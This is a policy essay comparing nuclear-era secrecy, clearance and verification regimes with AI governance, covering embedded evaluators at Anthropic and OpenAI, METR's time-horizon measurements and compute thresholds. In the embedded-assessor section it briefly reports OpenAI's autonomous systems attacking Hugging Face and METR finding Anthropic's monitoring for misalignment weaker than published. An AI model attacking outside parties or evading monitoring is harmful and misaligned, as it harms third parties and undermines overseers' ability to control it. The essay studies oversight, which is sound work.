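Fellowships for newcomers depend least on companies' inside knowledge. A fellow who has spent a few months testing open-weight models could already ask a company the kind of rude questions that Jerome Wiesner wanted from MacArthur's fellows. Exchanges between experts from rival states also need little inside knowledge at first, because Chinese and American scientists can teach each other how to test models that anyone can download. To compare how companies train their best models, they would need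 those companies' consent.

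## Legal records and access trials: who is let in?

Officials followed published rules when deciding which outsiders could study nuclear weapons, whereas an AI company can turn an outsider away without giving a reason. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began trials that let a few outside evaluators work inside their offices, which is the closest thing AI has to a security clearance.

### State secrecy and trade secrecy

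Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has classified it and its author does not work for the government. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and unclassified sources. A federal judge stopped The Progressive magazine from printing his article. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows such a ban.

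The same law sets out how outsiders can get access. An applicant goes through a background investigation and must need the information for her work, and she can ask for a hearing if officials refuse her. From the mid-1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission also issued permits to companies that wanted secret data for civilian uses. The commission could also withdraw clearance, as it did in 1954 from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, after a hearing that examined, among other things, his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Clearance was therefore a poor guarantee of independence, but a university could plan for it because it knew what an applicant had to do.

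Most of what AI companies do not publish is protected as a trade secret instead. American law protects information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, as long as the owner makes a reasonable effort to keep it secret. It does not forbid anyone from discovering the same thing independently. An AI researcher who did what Morland did, and reconstructed a company's training method from public clues, could publish it and teach it to her students.

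Trade secrecy is worse for outsiders who cannot work out the secret for themselves, because they have no office to apply to for access and no right to a hearing. Trade secrets also don't expire, so historians may never see documents like the ones Wilson and Bernstein argue about. California, where many of the companies are, does not enforce most noncompete agreements, so a researcher can take her skills to a rival. But she still may not share her old employer's secrets with a class of policy fellows.

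### The 1985 directive on open research

In the early 1980s, Reagan administration officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning useful technology from American universities. In 1982, the Defense Department's objections led researchers to withdraw about a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego. The same year, a National Academy of Sciences panel reported that universities accounted for very little of the leakage.

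President Reagan settled the argument in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If the government needs to control federally funded fundamental research for national security, it has to classify that research. It may not otherwise restrict the work or its publication unless a statute, such as an export control law, allows it to. The Bush administration confirmed the policy in November 2001, weeks after the 11 September attacks.

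NSDD-189 set a clear boundary, so a department could teach unclassified research to all its students, including foreign ones, without asking which parts an official might later find sensitive. AI departments benefit from this today. But the directive separates fundamental research from proprietary research, whose results companies ordinarily keep to themselves, and gives outsiders no right to those results. Limiting government secrecy protected most of what a student needed when the government was the main source of secrecy, but it doesn't help when a company stops publishing.

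### Two papers on bird flu

Biosecurity experts learned in 2011 how hard it is to handle research that is dangerous but unclassified. Two teams with US government funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to show which mutations health officials should look for. The same details might also have helped someone start a pandemic with a virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Fouchier had sent his paper to Science, and Kawaoka his to Nature.

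In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. It was the board's first recommendation of this kind. The plan depended on giving the full text to flu researchers and health officials who needed it, but nobody had a system for doing so. Classifying the papers would have shut out most of the foreign scientists who tracked the virus, and NSDD-189 left the government few options between classification and openness.

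The compromise lasted about three months. In February 2012 experts meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board considered revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad.

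Although the redaction plan failed, the dispute probably taught the field a lot. Flu researchers suspended this kind of experiment for a year while they argued about it in journals and at public meetings. People outside the two laboratories could join the debate because they already knew how virologists adapt a virus to a new host.

AI companies now routinely release conclusions without the details and show a fuller version to selected readers, which the board could not arrange. This is easier for the companies because they own the information and can bind each reader by contract. They also choose the readers, whereas in 2012 governments, journals and an international body all had a say.

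### Signs of state secrecy in AI

The American government could classify some AI work, but a 2009 executive order lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. That can include the results of the government's own tests and a company's research under a defence contract, but not most of what a company discovers with its own money.

Some tests of AI models must be secret because they involve secret information. To check whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, an examiner must know the right answers, and the Atomic Energy Act restricts access to them. The US National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Anthropic's models for this in a top-secret setting in 2024. An expert in this area of AI policy needs a security clearance, as a weapons physicist does.

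The June 2026 order that stopped the American AI testing centre from publishing its assessments is less severe than classification, since nobody goes to prison for working out the same result. But it is worse for outsiders in one respect, because it includes no procedure for a professor to apply to read the assessments.

### The first embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside an AI company. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests come too late. A model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester cannot see by examining the model.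 In one incident Apollo cites, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the problem arose long before there was a finished model to test.

The non-profit evaluator METR had tried a broader approach in the spring. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning. After the Hugging Face attack became public, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to go further and give outsiders access like an employee's.

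Anthropic was first to announce an arrangement, on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a team from METR with employee-like access, intended to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives more of the terms. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow, preset categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

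A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with a defined subject. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

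Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, set out the conditions of each group's access and show how much narrower it is than at Anthropic.

| Arrangement | People and time | What the assessors can use | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools much like those of Anthropic's risk teams; open conversation with staff | No veto; redactions in narrow categories |
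| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, saved copies from partway through training, and training records; pre-approved staff | Redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, selected internal tests, and transcripts of earlier runs | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

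Under an unusual restriction reported by Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the point or Apollo can establish it in some other way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The restriction seriously hampers learning as well as reporting, because employees know which tests their colleagues distrust and which problems were never written down, and a visitor is most likely to hear about these in casual conversation.

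Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made a related complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. But OpenAI did not have to admit anyone, and it is too early to call the pilot a failure because the first reports have not yet appeared.

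Parts of these agreements resemble a clearance system. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. The defined scope works like a need-to-know rule. If OpenAI refuses someone, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Everyone who hears the appeal therefore belongs to the organisation under assessment or its parent foundation. A physicist who lost his clearance also appealed to the government that had revoked it, but that government was at least answerable to voters.

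The companies also control how long the access lasts. The pilots at OpenAI have end dates, and OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any access beyond what was agreed. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. Ending such a visible arrangement would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but it would give less in a crisis, when the company might have more to lose from what METR was about to publish.

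### What METR learned from unpublished material

METR's reviews of Anthropic give some idea of what outsiders miss. In May, before the embedding began, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests. It found the argument's evidence inadequate because Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and counted one missing answer as negative.

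In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their makers did not intend, posed little risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

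The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Even a careful, well-trained reader of the public report would have formed too favourable a view of that monitoring.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed no conclusions during the company's check before publication. That counts in Anthropic's favour, because the review was unflattering. But a reviewer who knows that a company can veto her work may soften it before the company sees it, and outsiders could not detect this.

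In November METR published the results of a closer study of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks from 12 August and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

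Here too the private account was less reassuring than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

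These two examples come from one company, and METR had more reason to mention a gap between the versions than a match. They still suggest that access changes an expert's judgement as well as adding detail to it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November review, but the redaction categories it announced in October for the embedded team are much narrower. If Anthropic keeps to those categories, later reports should contain more of the evidence.

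### Consent and compulsion

A committee of the British House of Commons tried to see the redacted evidence. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. A week later, Pip White, who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information, because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster (White, 2026). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

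American legislators had better access in the nuclear field. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a joint committee of Congress and required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it fully informed. The committee hired its own staff, who learned the secrets and could question the commission's experts. By contrast, a few employees of a non-profit have seen evidence at Anthropic that an elected committee cannot see, and the committee's advisers have no way to learn the same things.

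The European Commission can compel more than Byrne's committee could. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluation can be done through the company's interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can restrict the sale of its model in Europe.

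Compelled access prevents a company from showing only its best side to visitors it chooses, but it does not let experts work alongside the engineers. The Commission's evaluations investigate a particular model, so evaluators would see a company when something might be wrong, not during months of ordinary work. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and companies could use that exemption to keep the Commission away from the early stages of development, which Apollo considers very important. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so forced disclosure would inform its own staff and experts much more than the public.

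The EU needs people who know what to ask companies for. An official who demands "all relevant test results" may receive thousands of files, while someone who has worked inside a company is more likely to request the few that matter. METR already gives technical help to the EU's AI Office and works with Britain's AI Security Institute. The experience people gain through voluntary access could therefore make compulsory access more effective, but it could also leave the regulator dependent on a few people who needed the companies' consent to gain it.

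### A few specialists or a wider field

Embedding has trained very few people so far. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI total twelve people, and the other assessors are unlikely to add many more. The biosecurity fellowship at Johns Hopkins takes twice that number every year. A small mechanism can still be worthwhile, as Jason was with only a few dozen members at a time. But Jason's members went back to their universities in the autumn and taught people who would never hold a clearance.

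METR's staff are less free to teach what they learn. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for handling sensitive information. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use codenames for it. This is sensible, because companies would stop sharing information if their secrets leaked, but it also means that other METR staff may learn nothing from the work.

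Embedded assessors can still share some of their tacit knowledge, such as how to question a company or which kinds of evidence tend to mislead, without revealing anyone's secrets. In September, METR's president told a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Such testimony gives senators conclusions, but it does not teach their staff to reach their own.

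The published reports could teach more if they showed readers how to do the work. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A student can run a repeatable test on an open-weight model. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR has assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without any company involvement. Transluce has promised to list what it asked OpenAI for and what OpenAI refused. A teacher could use that list to show students what evidence an experienced evaluator asks for.

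Field-builders could also fund a place on each embedded team for a trainee from a university or government office who would return there afterwards. METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, so it depends on other funders, who could make such places a condition of their grants. That would avoid the consulting fees that compromised some arms control experts, though not the social ties. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. The trainee would come from outside that circle, but the company would probably have to approve her, and it has good reason to prefer people it already knows.

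Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. METR can publish its findings, whereas American bank examiners' reports are confidential, so METR serves the public better in that respect. But bank supervision is much better at training experts. Bank regulators hire people early in their careers and send them into banks with experienced examiners for several years before they qualify. A bank cannot turn a trainee away for lack of experience, because the law requires it to open its books to whomever the regulator sends. An AI regulator with the same right could train its own examiners this way, without having to draw them all from the companies or the few organisations the companies have chosen to admit.

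## Measurements of speed: does AI change faster than experts can be trained?

Bank examiners can spend several years qualifying because most of what they learn in the first year is still true in the last. A policy fellow who studies the newest AI models may find them outdated by the time she finishes her course. How serious this problem is depends on how fast AI changes and how much of an expert's knowledge goes out of date as it does.

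### How fast AI is improving

METR, the non-profit that has evaluators inside Anthropic, publishes the best-known measure of the pace. Its staff collect tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically. They pay skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and take the geometric mean of the successful times. Then they run an AI model on each task six times and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a person needs:

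log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and α and β come from fitting the curve to the model's results. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is 2^(α/β), the value of t at which p is one half.

A model's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it did not have an even chance on every task of about that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

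The horizon has grown exponentially. In January, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 196 days since 2019. The estimate was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had one of 320 minutes.

In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, and the doubling time usually quoted for the earlier chart is four months. Four months is a reasonable current figure for software tasks, and the longer-run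 doubling time is seven months.

Outsiders who reanalysed METR's data found the growth rate more reliable than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A systematic error in those times could still make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

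Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, accept the exponential growth but show that extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also note that METR had no valid human timings for 29 per cent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. This is a bigger problem for long tasks. In January METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and by May it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

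A policy expert will probably want to know about ordinary work, which is messier than METR's tasks. The people METR times know little about the project, like a new employee or a freelancer, so the horizon overstates how much of an experienced employee's work a model can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models finish 80 per cent of the time, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's data implied and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam converted scores from a different index into METR's units. But OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

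Progress on real work has still been quick. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability began rising faster around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are hard to check.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects, is a second measure of the pace. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored 8 per cent on the full set. Claude Fable 5.2, announced on 9 November in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), scored 74.2 per cent. Part of the rise probably comes from the software tools Fable 5.2 was allowed to use. An official who learned in early 2025 that AI fails nearly all expert-level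 questions would have been badly out of date 22 months later.

### A twenty-month fellowship

Suppose applications for a one-year policy fellowship close eight months before it starts, so a fellow finishes 20 months after applying. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows roughly sevenfold in that time. If it doubles every four months, it grows 32-fold. METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, which implies growth of 14-fold to about 50-fold over the 20 months.

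Other kinds of training, and the negotiations that experts train for, can take much longer.

| Activity | Length | Growth if task length doubles every seven months | Growth if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-secret clearance in the United States | About 8 months | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship | 10 months | 3-fold | 6-fold |
| Policy fellowship, from application to completion | 20 months | 7-fold | 32-fold |
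| Talks that produced the ABM Treaty, 1969 to 1972 | 30 months | 20-fold | 180-fold |
| American doctorate in science | About 6 years | 1,200-fold | 260,000-fold |

Security clearance times vary widely from person to person, and British doctorates usually take three or four years. Negotiating a treaty can take longer. The United States and the Soviet Union began the START talks on long-range nuclear weapons in 1982 and signed the treaty in 1991.

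The larger numbers make poor forecasts. If a five-hour horizon grew 260,000-fold, it would cover tasks that take one person more than 600 years of full-time work, and it is not clear what such a task would be. The calculation mainly shows that the designers of a doctoral programme cannot know what AI will be able to do when their students graduate.

### What goes out of date and what lasts

The time horizon measures what a model can do, and an expert's knowledge is largely about other things, so a 32-fold increase in task length does not make a proportional share of what a fellow learned false. If she learned in her first month that the best model could manage five-hour tasks, that fact would soon be wrong, but the definition of a time horizon and the reasons to distrust one based on five human timings would still be correct.

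The 20 months also overstate how stale her knowledge is, because they include the eight months before the fellowship starts, when she has not yet learned anything from it. Staleness depends on the delay between a lesson and its use. A programme could therefore teach statistics, law and the workings of government first, and leave current models until the final weeks.

Facts about what models can do go out of date fastest. On 14 January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she thought her forecast was much too low. The estimate was very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. But if a specialist's forecast can look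 wrong within two months, a syllabus that a committee approved a year ago is unlikely to be right about current abilities.

Testing methods last somewhat longer. METR built its own software for running tests, Vivaria, in 2023 and replaced it in January 2026 with Inspect, which the British AI Security Institute developed. Staff who knew only Vivaria had to learn a new tool. When METR ran five models on the same tasks with both tools, the results differed only slightly, so the staff's understanding of fair testing carried over.

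The statistical methods behind such tests are much older than the models. Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory, which psychologists developed in the mid-twentieth century to compare exam candidates who answer questions of different difficulty. They treated the AI models as the candidates and found a flaw in one of the most influential charts in AI. Someone who had learned the theory before large language models existed could have followed their argument.

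The logic of verification also still applies. An inspector has to ask what a cheater would hide, what an honest site needs to protect and how many false alarms a government will accept. Chemical weapons negotiators worked through these questions decades ago, and the people designing rules for access to AI companies now face them too.

Some parts of law and government change slowly and others change quickly. NSDD-189, the American directive on open research, dates from 1985 and still protects AI departments. But the White House tied federal research money to DNA screening in 2024 and replaced that policy in 2026, and the American government's AI testing centre has had three names since 2023. Agencies are slow to change how they draft rules, consult other departments and defend their budgets, but the rules in force and the officials responsible for them can change as quickly as the models.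 A programme that updates its technical lessons but not its policy lessons will still produce out-of-date experts.

These examples support the division between perishable and durable knowledge, but they don't measure how quickly either kind decays. Field-builders could measure this by keeping the policy memos that fellows write, then asking new specialists a year or two later to mark which statements are still true and which recommendations they would still make. Comparing memos on model abilities with memos on inspection rules would show whether the division holds and how often each part of a course needs rewriting.

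Knowledge can also lose its value while still being true, because a model can supply it. This has not yet happened with judgement, or at least not fully. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models' evaluation designs were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A course that focuses on judgement is a good choice for now, though models may come to supply that too within the length of a career.

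### Nuclear weapons also developed quickly

Nuclear technology developed quickly at first. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the United States tested the first bomb six and a half years later, in July 1945. A student who began a doctorate at the time of the discovery might have finished it around the time of the test. Seven years after the test, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb hundreds of times more powerful.

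The Manhattan Project could not wait for universities to train bomb designers. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave new arrivals at Los Alamos five lectures on how a bomb might work. The lectures were enough to get them started because they had already spent years learning physics that would stay useful. They needed only the latest results, which were secret and changing from month to month.

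Arms control experts arrived later, when the pace of change was more manageable. By the late 1950s the basic physics of the bomb was more than a decade old, and a specialist could expect it to stay the same throughout her career. Missiles, however, were still changing. During the talks that led to the ABM Treaty, the United States began to deploy missiles that each carried several warheads aimed at separate targets. The accompanying 1972 agreement limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads per missile, so both countries could keep adding warheads. The negotiators understood the new missiles well enough, but their governments did not agree to stop them in time.

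The difference between the two fields is therefore real, but narrower than the claim that AI is fast and nuclear weapons were slow. The nuclear field trained most of its policy experts after its fastest period of discovery, while AI governance has to train them during such a period, and a slower one may not come soon. METR found that Anthropic's models were recently improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so field-builders should plan for continued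 acceleration without treating it as certain.

### Ways to keep experts current

Shorter courses are the most obvious remedy, and some AI programmes already last only a few weeks or months. They suit people who already have the durable knowledge, as Serber's listeners did. For a recent graduate who has never worked in government or studied statistics, cutting a year-long course to ten weeks would remove the lessons most likely to stay useful. She would do better with the full year, followed by a few days of updates every few months.

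Rotation through companies gives people recent experience, but that experience also becomes outdated. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold while a company researcher spends a year's leave at a university. By the end of that year, her knowledge of her employer's best models would be out of date. Repeated stays of two or three months at a company would keep visitors more current than a single long one, but they would require more supervision, and the company would have to approve each return.

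Hiring mid-career specialists saves the most training time. A chemical weapons inspector, a bank examiner or a statistician from a medicines regulator has spent years learning how organisations hide problems and how to test a claim. She could learn the basics of current AI in a few months by working beside someone who tests models every week. But her instincts come from fields where last year's evidence is usually good enough. She would also expect a senior salary, so a foundation could hire fewer specialists than new graduates.

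AI models can help fellows learn, and they improve at the same pace as the subject. A fellow can ask one to explain a new paper, set her exercises or list the differences between two companies' safety reports. This is safest for facts she can check against the originals. It is a poor way to learn whether a company's argument is convincing, partly because models have been weaker at judgement and partly because that company may have made the model she is using. Comparing answers from several developers' models would reduce this conflict of interest, though the models may make some of the same errors.

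The last remedy is to prepare agreements before governments want them. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that governments, AI companies and security experts must shape the technology together before present choices limit later ones. One precedent is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed them there. But neither superpower badly wanted such weapons, whereas governments and companies already want more capable AI.

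Preparation can also save time when talks begin. The United States and Russia negotiated New START, their 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in about a year, compared with nine years for the original START. New START was less ambitious and relations were better, but negotiators could also reuse definitions and inspection methods from the original treaty, and some had worked with those methods for years. Drafting an AI agreement in advance would give trainees similar practice, even if no government signed it.

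A draft can also go out of date, especially its technical parts. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed on a worldwide network of about 170 stations to detect nuclear tests. Political talks began that October. In January the American delegation presented data from new underground tests showing that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Soviet negotiators suspected that Washington was looking for a way out. Drafters of AI agreements should expect the same problem with any limit based on current models, and should settle in advance who can revise it and on what evidence.

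## Technical evidence: can chips play the part of uranium?

Since the late 1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has treated 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a "significant quantity". With roughly that much, the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. Its inspectors visit civilian nuclear sites to detect promptly whether anyone has diverted that much. A limit on what AI models can do would need frequent revision, so many people have looked for something physical that AI inspectors could count instead, usually advanced chips.

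### What a fixed quantity does for a profession

The significant quantity gives inspectors a definite problem, which is to show that nobody has taken 8 kilograms of plutonium from a plant that may handle tonnes. They compare what the plant should hold with what it does hold:

Unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A result above zero could mean theft or imprecise measurement, so inspectors have to know the likely error in each term. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and the error is 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone could not rule out a diversion at such a plant, so inspectors have to add other methods.

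*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes methods of nuclear inspection, many of them surprisingly simple. Inspectors count items, measure them with tape measures and tip cans of nuclear material to test their weight. They use radiation detectors to find dummy items, send samples to laboratories and check buildings against declared floor plans. Where people cannot safely stay, they leave cameras and tamper-evident containers. This work employs chemists, statisticians and instrument makers. They can teach it to their successors because plutonium's properties do not change, so a detector that worked in 1980 would still find it today.

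The amount of weapon-usable material is also a close measure of the nuclear danger. Baker explains that getting this material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while designing and assembling one is relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

Thomas Cochran, the American who proposed the joint seismic stations of 1986, and a colleague argued in 1995 that the IAEA should cut its figures to about an eighth, because a skilled designer needs much less material. But both limits were in kilograms, and inspectors could have used much the same instruments to enforce either one.

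Counting declared material also missed secret sites. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system. Inspectors now need colleagues who can read satellite images and trade records. Syria, for example, told the IAEA that it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the barite's purpose as acid filtration. The profession could take on this work because it already had an employer, a legal mandate and trained staff.

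### Why a number of operations is a poor substitute

Legislators have tried to give AI a comparable number by setting compute thresholds, measured in the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can change the number. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10²⁶. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used 10²⁶ but set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, presumably because a small specialised model could be dangerous.

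Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take only 10²⁵ about 27 months later. Baker notes that regulators would therefore have to update any threshold. By comparison, better designs have reduced the plutonium needed for a bomb only several-fold in eighty years.

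Some ways of getting a capable model add little to the total computation used in training. A developer can improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer. Model weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied, so someone who steals or downloads them does not have to train the model.

A compute threshold is still a simple way to decide which developers a regulator should question first, since a company knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training. But 10²⁵ operations cannot serve as a basis for a student's training the way 8 kilograms of plutonium does, because legislators chose the number for convenience and will probably replace it. The methods she would learn for estimating compute also rely on a company's own records.

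Chips are at least physical objects, so an inspector can count the ones in a building. Unlike plutonium, they are not used up. A thousand chips can train a small model this month or a much larger one over two years, so an inspector has to know what the chips have been used for as well as where they are.

### The case for chips and the case against

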